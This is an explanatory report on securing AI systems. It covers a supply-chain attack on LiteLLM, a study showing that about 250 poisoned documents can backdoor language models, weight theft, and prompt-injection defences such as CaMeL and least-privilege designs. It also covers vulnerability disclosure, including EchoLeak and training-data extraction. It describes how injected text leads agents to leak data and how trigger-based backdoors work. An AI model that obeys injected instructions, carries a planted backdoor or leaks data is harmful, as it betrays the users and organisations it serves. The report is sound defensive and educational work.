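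In May, someone at the company accidentally put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform where AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. Staff noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a token, a credential that lets a program act on somebody's behalf. The platform only needed a token that could propose changes on GitHub, but this one belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's powers.

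The attacker used those powers to collect more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers, and then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. That change needed an approval the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the requirement. Releases normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but the company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to speed up bug fixes, so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to trigger the release and another to approve it.

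The malicious version of LiteLLM was available for less than two hours on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers install Python libraries. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models those accounts could run. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the release, so a signature check would have confirmed that the malicious version came from LiteLLM.

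Restricting the token to the platform's job, which was proposing changes in a few repositories, would have stopped this attack. Wang's account supports this, since the attacker could not get the crucial change approved until they used the owner's token to remove the need for approval. Cancelling the exposed key in May would also have worked, but it depended on somebody remembering. Requiring the physical device would not have been enough because, as Wang concedes, an attacker with the owner's token could have removed that requirement too.

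LiteLLM had suffered a similar attack in March. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* traces it to a script that installed the newest version of Trivy, a security scanner, each time the release pipeline ran, without checking its hash. When attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, the pipeline installed it. LiteLLM then rebuilt the pipeline with isolated environments and short-lived credentials, according to its *v1.83.0* release notes. In October the attacker bypassed these protections through a side project that held a more powerful credential than the pipeline did.

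Customers could have protected themselves both times. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published after the March attack, recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every library so that the installer rejects anything else. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was latest, and it counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in March. The report also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that ignores releases less than, for example, three days old. PyPI removed the malicious releases within two and a half hours in March and in under two hours in October, so a three-day cooldown would have been more than long enough.

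A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a tool that lets those through. The cooldown relies on someone else noticing the malware first. Security researchers routinely scan new uploads, but in March PyPI also received 13 reports from worried users, and it would receive fewer such reports if every user waited to install new releases.

### Poisoned training data

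An attacker can also influence a model without touching its files, by planting material in its training data. This is called data poisoning. In one form, the attacker installs a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, which anyone can add to, so an attacker can plant text meant to corrupt a model. Researchers used to measure these poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, which made large models look relatively safe because even a small share of a huge dataset is a lot of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute,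 Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights, from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in with the ordinary ones. Each poisoned document contained a passage of normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of data. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in all.

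They then asked each model to continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and measured the difference in perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with increases above 200, while their text without the trigger stayed coherent. With 100, the attack failed. The backdoor also became effective at about the same stage of training in small and large models, although the large ones had been trained on far more clean text by then.

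A poisoning attack that needs a fixed number of documents is harder to defend against than one that needs a fixed percentage of the training data. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If an attack needed 0.1 per cent of the training data, a share that earlier researchers had tested, the attacker would need about 7,000 documents to poison the 600-million-parameter model and about 155,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Developers would then gain protection by training larger models on more data. If 250 documents are enough for both, the attacker needs no more documents for the larger model, and defence gets harder because a larger dataset draws on more web pages where somebody could plant text and the poison is a smaller part of it. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the tokens. If clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones, a reviewer who read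 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results. In these tests, the attacker controlled both the question and the answer in each poisoned example. A hostile customer of the shop writes only the email, and the shop's staff write the reply, so a dishonest employee or data contractor is the more likely attacker at this stage.

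The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are much bigger. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers do not know whether a subtler one, such as an agent leaking files in a particular situation, would take more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives the safety training that developers normally add, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. In one experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. The figure of 250 is best treated as a result for one kind of attack. The finding that success depends on the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, has more support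 because it held for three behaviours and at two stages of training.

Filtering can remove much of the crudely poisoned data. The documents in the main experiment would be easy to catch because each contains a long run of random text that is unlikely to appear on a genuine web page. Fluent, plausible poisoned documents are much harder to tell from genuine ones. Souly and colleagues also cite work in which a model learned hidden responses to particular prompts that never appeared in its training text, so developers cannot rely on searching for suspicious phrases.

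Provenance records can show whether a dataset was altered between collection and training. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers record a signed hash of each dataset in a bill of materials. If the dataset changes, the hash no longer matches. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform that creates these records itself during training, so others don't have to trust the developer's account of which data was used. However, the platform supports only a few approved kinds of training job. Neither system can detect whether a web page was already poisoned when the developer copied it, because the hash would match the poisoned version. But if researchers later find that a website contained poisoned data in March, for example, a developer with good records can identify which models were trained on it and retrain them from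 a clean copy.

### Stolen weights

Some attackers want to copy a model rather than change it. After the October attack, LiteLLM's users could cancel their stolen keys and issue new ones. A developer cannot disable stolen weights, because a thief needs only the file to run the model on other computers. The developer also cannot update the stolen copy, see who is using it or confirm that it has been deleted. The thief can remove the model's safeguards by training it further, as people already do with openly published models.

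Encryption protects a model file in storage or in transit, but the server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder who controls the server may still get them. Encrypting an entire file also prevents programs from loading only the parts they need, according to *CryptoTensors*, which proposes an encrypted version of the safetensors file format.

Because model weights are so large, developers can also slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could send that out over a ten-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. With a limit of ten megabits per second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, giving security staff a much better chance of noticing. The limit need not disrupt service for customers, because the model's answers are tiny compared with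 its weights.

How much protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND, defines five security levels according to the strongest attackers a company at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
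| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies on routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

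Their early recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and running programmes against insider threats. They judged that even a willing company could not reach the fifth level at the time without further research and help from national security agencies.

Developers disclose little about how secure their systems are, partly because the details would help attackers. Anthropic published one of the fuller accounts, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It describes more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and a limit on outgoing traffic of the kind discussed above. Anthropic aimed these controls at sophisticated attackers without state backing. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company, so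 it was promising less than full level 3 security on RAND's scale. The account is Anthropic's own, and outsiders could not confirm from it that the controls worked.

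## Limiting the harm a manipulated model can do

An attacker who cannot steal a model or tamper with its files may still be able to mislead it through prompt injection. The attacker can type hostile text into the product (direct injection) or leave it in a web page, document or delivery note that the model will read while doing a task for someone else (indirect injection). In the indirect case, the person using the model may never see the text.

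### Why a complete fix is unlikely

A language model has no equivalent of the parameterized query, because it receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text. David C of the NCSC therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection. He suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its greater privileges on their behalf. Programmers can correct an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". No product will remove this risk, so a company has to manage it, and if it cannot tolerate the risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He notes that SQL injection became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and he fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most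 kinds of application.

His argument applies to models as they now work, and some recent ones resist these attacks well. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran 949 attack cases against each of five models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of cases against GPT-4.1, in 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that this last result doesn't show immunity, because it may reflect the particular attacks they used. They cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model. Ma, Li and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* (2026) that filters that try to detect injected instructions also failed against attackers who adapted to them.

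### Planning for a misled model

Designers cannot rule out a successful injection, so they need to decide in advance how much damage one could do. David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The shop's team can test its design by imagining a dishonest customer using the order lookup and the refund tool himself. If the lookup accepts any order number, he can read every customer's address, which the team can prevent by limiting the lookup to his own orders.

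Least privilege, a long-established security rule, gives each component only the access its task requires. David C relays a version for language models from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, a programmer who proposed one of the designs described below. Under this version, when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading a customer's email, the assistant should be able to do what she could do on the shop's website, such as view her own orders and request a refund, but it should not be able to approve the refund. If it reads her email together with a note from the courier, it should keep only the privileges that she and the courier share. They share very few, so the shop has a good reason to process the two texts separately.

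Least privilege cannot fully protect a refund assistant, because the assistant needs a tool that issues refunds, and that tool can pay dishonest customers as well as honest ones. Designers therefore separate the component that reads untrusted text from the component that acts. The reader has no tools and sends the actor only a narrow message, such as an order number and one of five categories, so the actor never sees the original text. A hostile email can still make the reader choose the wrong category, but it cannot pass its own wording to the actor. The separation fails if the reader sends a free-text summary to another model, because the summary can contain the attacker's instruction.

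### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The patterns are based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this condition reliably, so each pattern makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

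| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the product gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong action from the list | Requests that the designers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what those calls contain, such as the text of an email | Changing course after seeing a result |
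| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about his own document | Tasks that do not divide up this way |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the reading model returns | Tasks that are hard to plan without seeing the text |
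| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading models | Corrupt the data that the program handles | Steps that the program did not provide for |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen from the request | Answers that depend on the user's exact words |

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. Under "plan, then execute", the model commits in advance to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. An outsider who has put a malicious entry in the calendar cannot add a recipient or another step, but he can still change what the email says.

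How much a plan restricts an agent also depends on what the planned tools can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies files and commits to using two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Both commands seem harmless, yet a misled model could use them to move confidential files to a public folder.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is the best-known example of "code, then execute". It also records where every value came from. Suppose the shop's manager asks an office agent to email a courier company a summary of the day's delivery complaints. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, the system works as follows.

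1. **Planning.** A privileged model reads the manager's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the complaints, has them summarised and emails the summary to the courier.
2. **Running.** An interpreter, the software that executes the program, stores the complaints in a variable. The privileged model never sees what the variable contains.
3. **Reading.** The program hands the complaints to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns the summary as another variable.
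4. **Tracking.** The interpreter records which sources each value depends on and what the program may do with it. The summary depends on the complaints, so the restrictions on the complaints apply to the summary too.
5. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the call with the shop's security policies. One policy might forbid emailing customers' private details to anyone without permission to read them. If the courier lacks that permission, the interpreter blocks the email.

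The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this approach as treating tool safety as a question of information flow. The system only has to track where a value came from and check whether values from that source may influence a given action, so it does not have to recognise malicious sentences. The survey also covers FIDES, which labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces the labels while the agent runs.

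Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that every tool call the agent makes belongs to a program written only from trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add a new one. If the manager had also asked the agent to alert a lawyer whenever a complaint mentions an injury, a false complaint could trigger the alert. It could not make the agent send the customer list to a stranger, because the program has no such step. The policies also limit what data can reach each tool. Neither protection ensures that the summary is accurate, since a hostile complaint can still distort what the quarantined model writes.

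The guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, somebody writes suitable policies, and the interpreter tracks every influence on a value. A manager who pastes a stranger's text into a request gives that stranger a way to reach the privileged model. CaMeL has no formal proof of soundness, and its designers called producing one an important next step. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that the interpreter missed some indirect influences, and that secret information could leak through the way the system retried failed programs. Programmers can close these gaps in the implementation, but until they do, "guarantee" slightly overstates the protection.

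CaMeL's designers also assumed a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague. One agent queried the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The summary contained an injected instruction from the database, and the coordinating agent included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the details to an outside address. The researchers propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with the record of origins attached to the data. In their tests across five models, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and none with separate channels.

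### How many tasks CaMeL gives up

Researchers usually measure the drawbacks of such defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks on and off. The last column counts only the attack runs that finished.

| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that failed |
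|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 378 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 357 of 357 |

Only five of 622 attacks succeeded with the policy checks off, so planning before reading stops nearly all of them. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the plan would never include. The checks stopped the remaining attacks, but they also kept the agent from completing nearly half of the tasks it could do without them.

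Policy checks cannot distinguish some legitimate tasks from attacks. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the amount and the payee come from a document that an outsider may have written. A policy against paying people named in untrusted documents blocks genuine bills as well as fraudulent ones. Garby and colleagues built a rival agent whose plan can approve such use of a document's data before the agent has read anything untrusted. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 runs, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where values came from cannot prevent such attacks once a user has decided to trust the document.

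The 37.5 per cent figure comes from only sixteen tasks, and its 95 per cent confidence interval extends almost 27 points either way. Garby and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own system. Other results nevertheless point in the same direction. In tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall but reduced task completion more than any other on four of the five models.

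Part of CaMeL's performance loss occurs even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss at an average of 21.6 percentage points on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. The agents mostly failed because they committed to a plan before seeing the data, which then required a step the plan lacked. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models get better at planning. Better planning will do less to reduce the loss from policy checks, because a stricter rule about payees blocks a genuine bill however capable the model is.

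CaMeL's benefits also depend on tools that do one thing each. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on agents that work through a shell, the text interface for giving commands to an operating system. The control did not measurably reduce successful attacks across five models, though the researchers limit this finding to their own adaptation of CaMeL. The control probably failed because a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a plan that includes it rules out very little.

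### The refund assistant, redesigned

CaMeL assumes that a trusted user gives the instructions and that the danger lies in material the agent reads along the way. The shop's assistant does not fit this description, because the stranger's email is itself the request. A privileged model could not safely read it. But nearly every email calls for one of a few procedures, and the shop's programmers can write and review those once instead of having a model plan afresh each time. The result combines several of the patterns:

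1. The customer logs in, and the program takes her identity from the login instead of from the email.
2. A reading model without tools fills in a form. It can enter an order number, one of a few types of request and one of a few reasons. An email that does not fit the form goes to a member of staff.
3. Ordinary code checks that the order is hers, that it is recent enough and that nobody has refunded it already. The code takes the amount from the payment record.
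4. The code pays refunds of up to £100 to the card the customer originally used. It stops paying automatically when the day's total reaches £6,000. Everything else waits for staff.
5. A second model drafts the reply from the form and the order record, without seeing the email. The code first removes any fields that customers can write in, such as delivery notes.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend similar measures for a furniture shop's chatbot: matching each request to a list of permitted ones, confining the chatbot to the logged-in customer's data, and removing the customer's words before the model writes its answer.

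The redesign changes the threats the shop's team listed earlier. A threat counts as "removed" only if the ordinary code works as intended, which testers can check in the usual way.

| Threat | After the redesign |
|---|---|
| An email obtains more than the customer paid | Removed: the amount comes from the payment record |
| An email sends a refund to somebody else's account | Removed: the code pays only the original card |
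| An email extracts another customer's address | Removed: neither model can look up orders |
| An email makes the reading model record "arrived damaged" when the goods were fine | Remains, but can yield only one refund on the sender's own order |
| A customer lies about damage | Remains, as it would with human staff |
| A thief logs in with a customer's password | Remains: the thief can see her orders but cannot collect the refund |
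| An employee raises the limits for a friend | Remains: a second person has to review changes to the code |
| Thousands of long emails run up the model bill | Remains: the shop still needs limits per sender |

The daily limit matters most if a wording that tricks the assistant spreads overnight, as in the earlier example that cost the shop £40,000. With the limit, automatic refunds would stop at £6,000, after about 75 payments of £80, and the rest would wait for staff in the morning. If the shop normally handles 60 refunds a day at that average, or £4,800, the limit will rarely affect honest customers, except after a bad batch of goods, when hundreds of people have genuine claims on the same day. The shop also loses the assistant's help with unusual emails, which often take staff the longest.

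### Default settings and the 2026 guidance

A small shop is unlikely to design all this itself. If it buys the assistant from a software company, its security will depend largely on the assistant's default settings. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies, announced by CISA (2026) on 1 May, covers many of these settings. Its broadest advice is that organisations should never give an agent unrestricted access and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an edition of the same guidance last modified in September, keeps that restriction.

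The agencies want each agent to have only the access its task requires, and only for as long as needed. They recommend an approved list of tools, credentials that expire when the job is done, and separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges. When uncertain, it should by default stop and refer the matter to a person. They also suggest introducing an agent in phases, giving it more access as its operators learn its limits. The refund assistant, for example, could be delivered with permission only to draft replies, so that the shop has to turn on refunds itself and choose a limit when it does.

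A product can also limit harm by checking permissions at every call instead of only at start-up. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that sorts customer support tickets gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that first decision. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the company had added without a proper review, uses account functions that should have needed a fresh check for every request, and then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checks at each call would have stopped the attacker much earlier.

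**Connections to tools.** The agencies ask developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and to authenticate every connection between agents and services in both directions. The assistant and the refund service must each prove their identity before the service accepts a request. The system should refuse any agent that is not on a register of approved agents. These measures stop impostors, but they do not detect a genuine agent that an email has misled. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker exploits a procurement agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent took those actions.

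The agencies want logging to be on by default, AI agents to be unable to write to the logs, and a person to review any request to delete them. David C suggests recording the model's full input, output and tool use. He expects attackers to need several attempts before an injection works, so a run of failed tool calls can give early warning. Complete logs also help the company work out who was affected when someone later reports a flaw. However, they are expensive to store and hard to search, and the agencies acknowledge that much of the material is repetitive. For the shop, a short record of each refund, with the form, the checks and the outcome, would probably be more useful day to day than the full text, which it could keep separately under tighter access.

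Loose permissions are a problem in agent products. Excessive autonomy or permissions accounted for a fifth of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues read closely, and the October attack on LiteLLM succeeded through a token with more permissions than it needed on a platform for coding agents. These cases do not show what share of commercial agents ship with unsafe settings.

Laboratory results help explain why a company might choose an unsafe default. In the banking tests by Garby and colleagues, turning off CaMeL's policy checks nearly doubled the number of tasks completed. A customer comparing two products for an afternoon would notice that difference but would probably never see one of the rare attacks that the checks prevent, so a company that leaves the checks on may lose the sale.

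The agencies' guidance is more useful as a list of options than as a standard, because it contains well over a hundred recommendations with little indication of which matter most. For example, the agencies list prompt-injection filters alongside strict limits on privileges, although the limits still work when a filter misses an attack. They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, but leave the shop to decide whether refunds qualify. They suggest classifying each action by its impact, its likelihood and how easily someone can reverse it. By that test, £20 refunds within a daily limit seem acceptable, but unlimited refunds do not.

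### When approval prompts help

Many products ask the user to approve risky actions. The usual objection is that this returns the burden to the customer, who soon stops reading the prompts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, though they give no measurements. They also note that the burden varies. A draft email is fairly easy to check on a desktop screen but much harder to check through a voice assistant. An assistant that runs commands on a computer might ask its user to approve dozens of commands that only a specialist would understand.

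The arithmetic supports the objection. Under the shop's threat model, a successful injection arrives about once every five days. If staff review all 60 refund requests a day, they see about 300 requests for each one that an injection produced. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take half an hour a day, and staff approve nearly every request. They are unlikely to still be reading carefully by the second week.

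Asking a person to confirm every action also conflicts with the principle that the maker should take responsibility for the customer's security. Like the hardening guides that CISA and its partners criticised in 2023, it leaves the customer to prevent harm that the maker could have prevented in code. For example, the software can check every time that a refund is no larger than the original payment, so no employee needs to confirm it.

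Approval prompts are easier to defend for the few decisions that code cannot make. Suppose the redesigned assistant's code settles 57 of the 60 daily refunds and refers three to staff. The same half hour now gives staff ten minutes for each, enough to look at a photograph or telephone the customer. Some small fraudulent refunds will go out unreviewed, and the shop accepts that loss because the daily limit caps it.

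The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also ask for human approval before any high-impact action, and insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need it. For decisions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents instead. This gives less protection if the agents use the same model and read the same email, since one text could mislead them all. A checking agent that sees only the form and the payment record would be harder to influence.

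The prompt should also show the amount, the recipient and the order from the shop's own records, because an attacker who has misled the model may also have shaped its explanation of why the refund is justified. Even then, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, a vigilant reviewer can miss information that an attacker has concealed in an outgoing message. Delaying actions that can wait also helps. If the shop holds a refund for a day, it can still cancel the refund when a suspicious pattern appears overnight.

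The shop can also test whether its staff still read the prompts by adding a few requests they ought to refuse, with no real money attached, and counting how many they approve. If staff approve most of these, the prompts are not protecting the shop, and it should move more of the decision into code or lower the limits.

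## Reporting and fixing flaws after release

Limits on a model's permissions reduce the damage from undiscovered flaws. When someone outside the company finds a flaw, the company needs a way to receive the report, fix the problem and warn customers. Software makers have an established procedure for this, but it suits the code around a model far better than the model itself.

### From private report to public advisory

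Suppose a researcher finds that a program used by many online shops lets any customer read other customers' orders. In CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the agency and its partners in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK recommend roughly these steps:

1. **Private report.** The researcher looks up the maker's disclosure policy, which lists the permitted tests and an address for reports. She sends a description and the smallest demonstration that proves her point. The maker replies within a few working days.
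2. **Confirmation.** The maker's staff reproduce the problem and rate its severity, without assuming that customers have followed the hardening guide.
3. **CVE number.** The maker, or another organisation with the authority to do so, assigns the vulnerability a public identifier so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously.
4. **Fix.** Programmers correct the code and look for other vulnerabilities of the same class. The researcher checks that the correction works.
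5. **Advisory.** The maker publishes the CVE record and a notice, open to anyone, that explains the severity and what customers need to do.

Both sides keep the vulnerability secret until customers can protect themselves. The agencies warn against a long wait, because an attacker may find the same weakness independently and each extra person who knows about it might leak it. They also oppose "silent fixes", updates that repair a vulnerability without mentioning it, because customers are much less likely to install them.

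Testing someone else's product can break anti-hacking laws, so the agencies suggest "safe harbor" wording for the policy. In it, the maker authorises good-faith research that follows the policy, promises not to sue over it, and agrees to confirm the authorisation if a third party sues. Researchers can also report flaws to CISA through its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, where analysts check for duplicates and then examine the problem with the maker.

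### Why complete records matter

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, a voluntary commitment that hundreds of software companies have signed, asks for two fields in every CVE record. One gives the root cause, using a standard list of weaknesses, so outsiders can see whether a company keeps repeating the same mistake. The other identifies the affected product in machine-readable form, so an organization's scanner can match new records against its installed programs.

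Suppose one maker publishes 40 CVE records in a year, 30 of them for SQL injection, and the next year publishes 12, with only one for SQL injection. A customer can reasonably infer that the maker searched for that whole class of vulnerability and removed most of it. If a rival publishes three records a year and leaves the root cause blank, the customer can't tell from the records whether the rival's product is safer or nobody looked for flaws. CISA expects that a company working to eliminate a class of vulnerability may report more CVEs for a while, and counts that as success if the class shrinks in the long run.

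At a minimum, the pledge requires signatories to issue CVEs for serious vulnerabilities that customers have to patch or that attackers are already exploiting. This leaves a gap for AI. When a developer fixes a model on its own servers, customers have nothing to patch, so the developer can keep the pledge without publishing a record unless attackers have exploited the flaw. CISA does not check whether signatories keep the pledge.

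### The surge of 2026

AI tools that find vulnerabilities have strained the CVE system. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that there were more than 67,000 new CVEs by mid-September. Submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database had already risen by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. No organisation can read all of the roughly 260 new records added each day, so organisations rely on software to pick out the relevant ones, and that software uses the field that names the affected product.

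Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks that a large and growing share of new vulnerability records have no machine-readable identifier. He complained that CISA's September plan for a "Quality Era" would do nothing about this. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said that many of the plan's proposed measures of success could already be calculated, but that nobody publishes them. The US government has also started Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought its promises were overblown but said it could be of some use in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

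Most of the vulnerabilities in this surge existed before anyone found them, so the surge does not mean that software became more dangerous. Finding them is the first step towards removing them. The danger lies in the interval between discovery and repair, which grows if maintainers receive reports faster than they can check them.

### Two flaws in AI products

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a vulnerability they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data. The researchers told Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers and published a record of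 it that June as CVE-2025-32711, although customers had nothing to install.

EchoLeak suited the ordinary process for reporting and fixing software flaws because it involved one product, one responsible company and an attacker who crossed a clear boundary. It also depended on software around the model, which Microsoft could change without retraining the model. The fix closed a path by which data could leak, but language models in general remain vulnerable to prompt injection.

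The other flaw was in the model's behaviour. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced passages copied from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August, waited 90 days and published their findings in November. They followed the usual practice for coordinated disclosure, but the flaw received no CVE. OpenAI could block requests of that form, but the memorised text was still in the weights, and a different request might extract it. The researchers also distinguished between stopping one exploit and fixing the vulnerability behind it.

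### Where the ordinary route fails

**Confirming a reported flaw in an AI system can take many attempts.** A conventional vulnerability usually works every time under the same conditions. But suppose an email fools the shop's refund assistant only once in 200 attempts. An employee who tries it 20 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong and may reject a valid report. The employee would need about 600 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the company then changes the model and sees no failures in another 600 attempts, it has good evidence that the rate is now below one in 200, but not that it is zero.

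**One flaw can affect many products.** If a hundred shops build assistants on the same model, a researcher's report to one of them may never reach the model's developer or the other 99. Other developers' models may have the same flaw. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues developed strings of text that defeated the safeguards of small open models, then found that the same strings often worked on commercial ones. A CVE record names affected products, but there may be no complete list of the products in which a particular model's behaviour causes harm.

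Some flaws cause harm without an attacker. The July 2026 guide defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration. A screening model that marks down applicants with foreign surnames harms them even if no one exploits it. Those applicants have good reason to report the flaw, but a security team could correctly reply that it is not a vulnerability.

Fixing a flaw in an AI system may require retraining the model, which can take much longer than writing a patch. The researcher who found the flaw then has to choose between keeping quiet while it persists and publishing an attack that still works. Keeping a flaw secret for ninety days makes sense when a patch is likely to arrive in that time.

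### What Longpre and colleagues propose

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes for general-purpose AI systems. It uses "flaw" broadly to include safety failures and other unwanted behaviour as well as security vulnerabilities.

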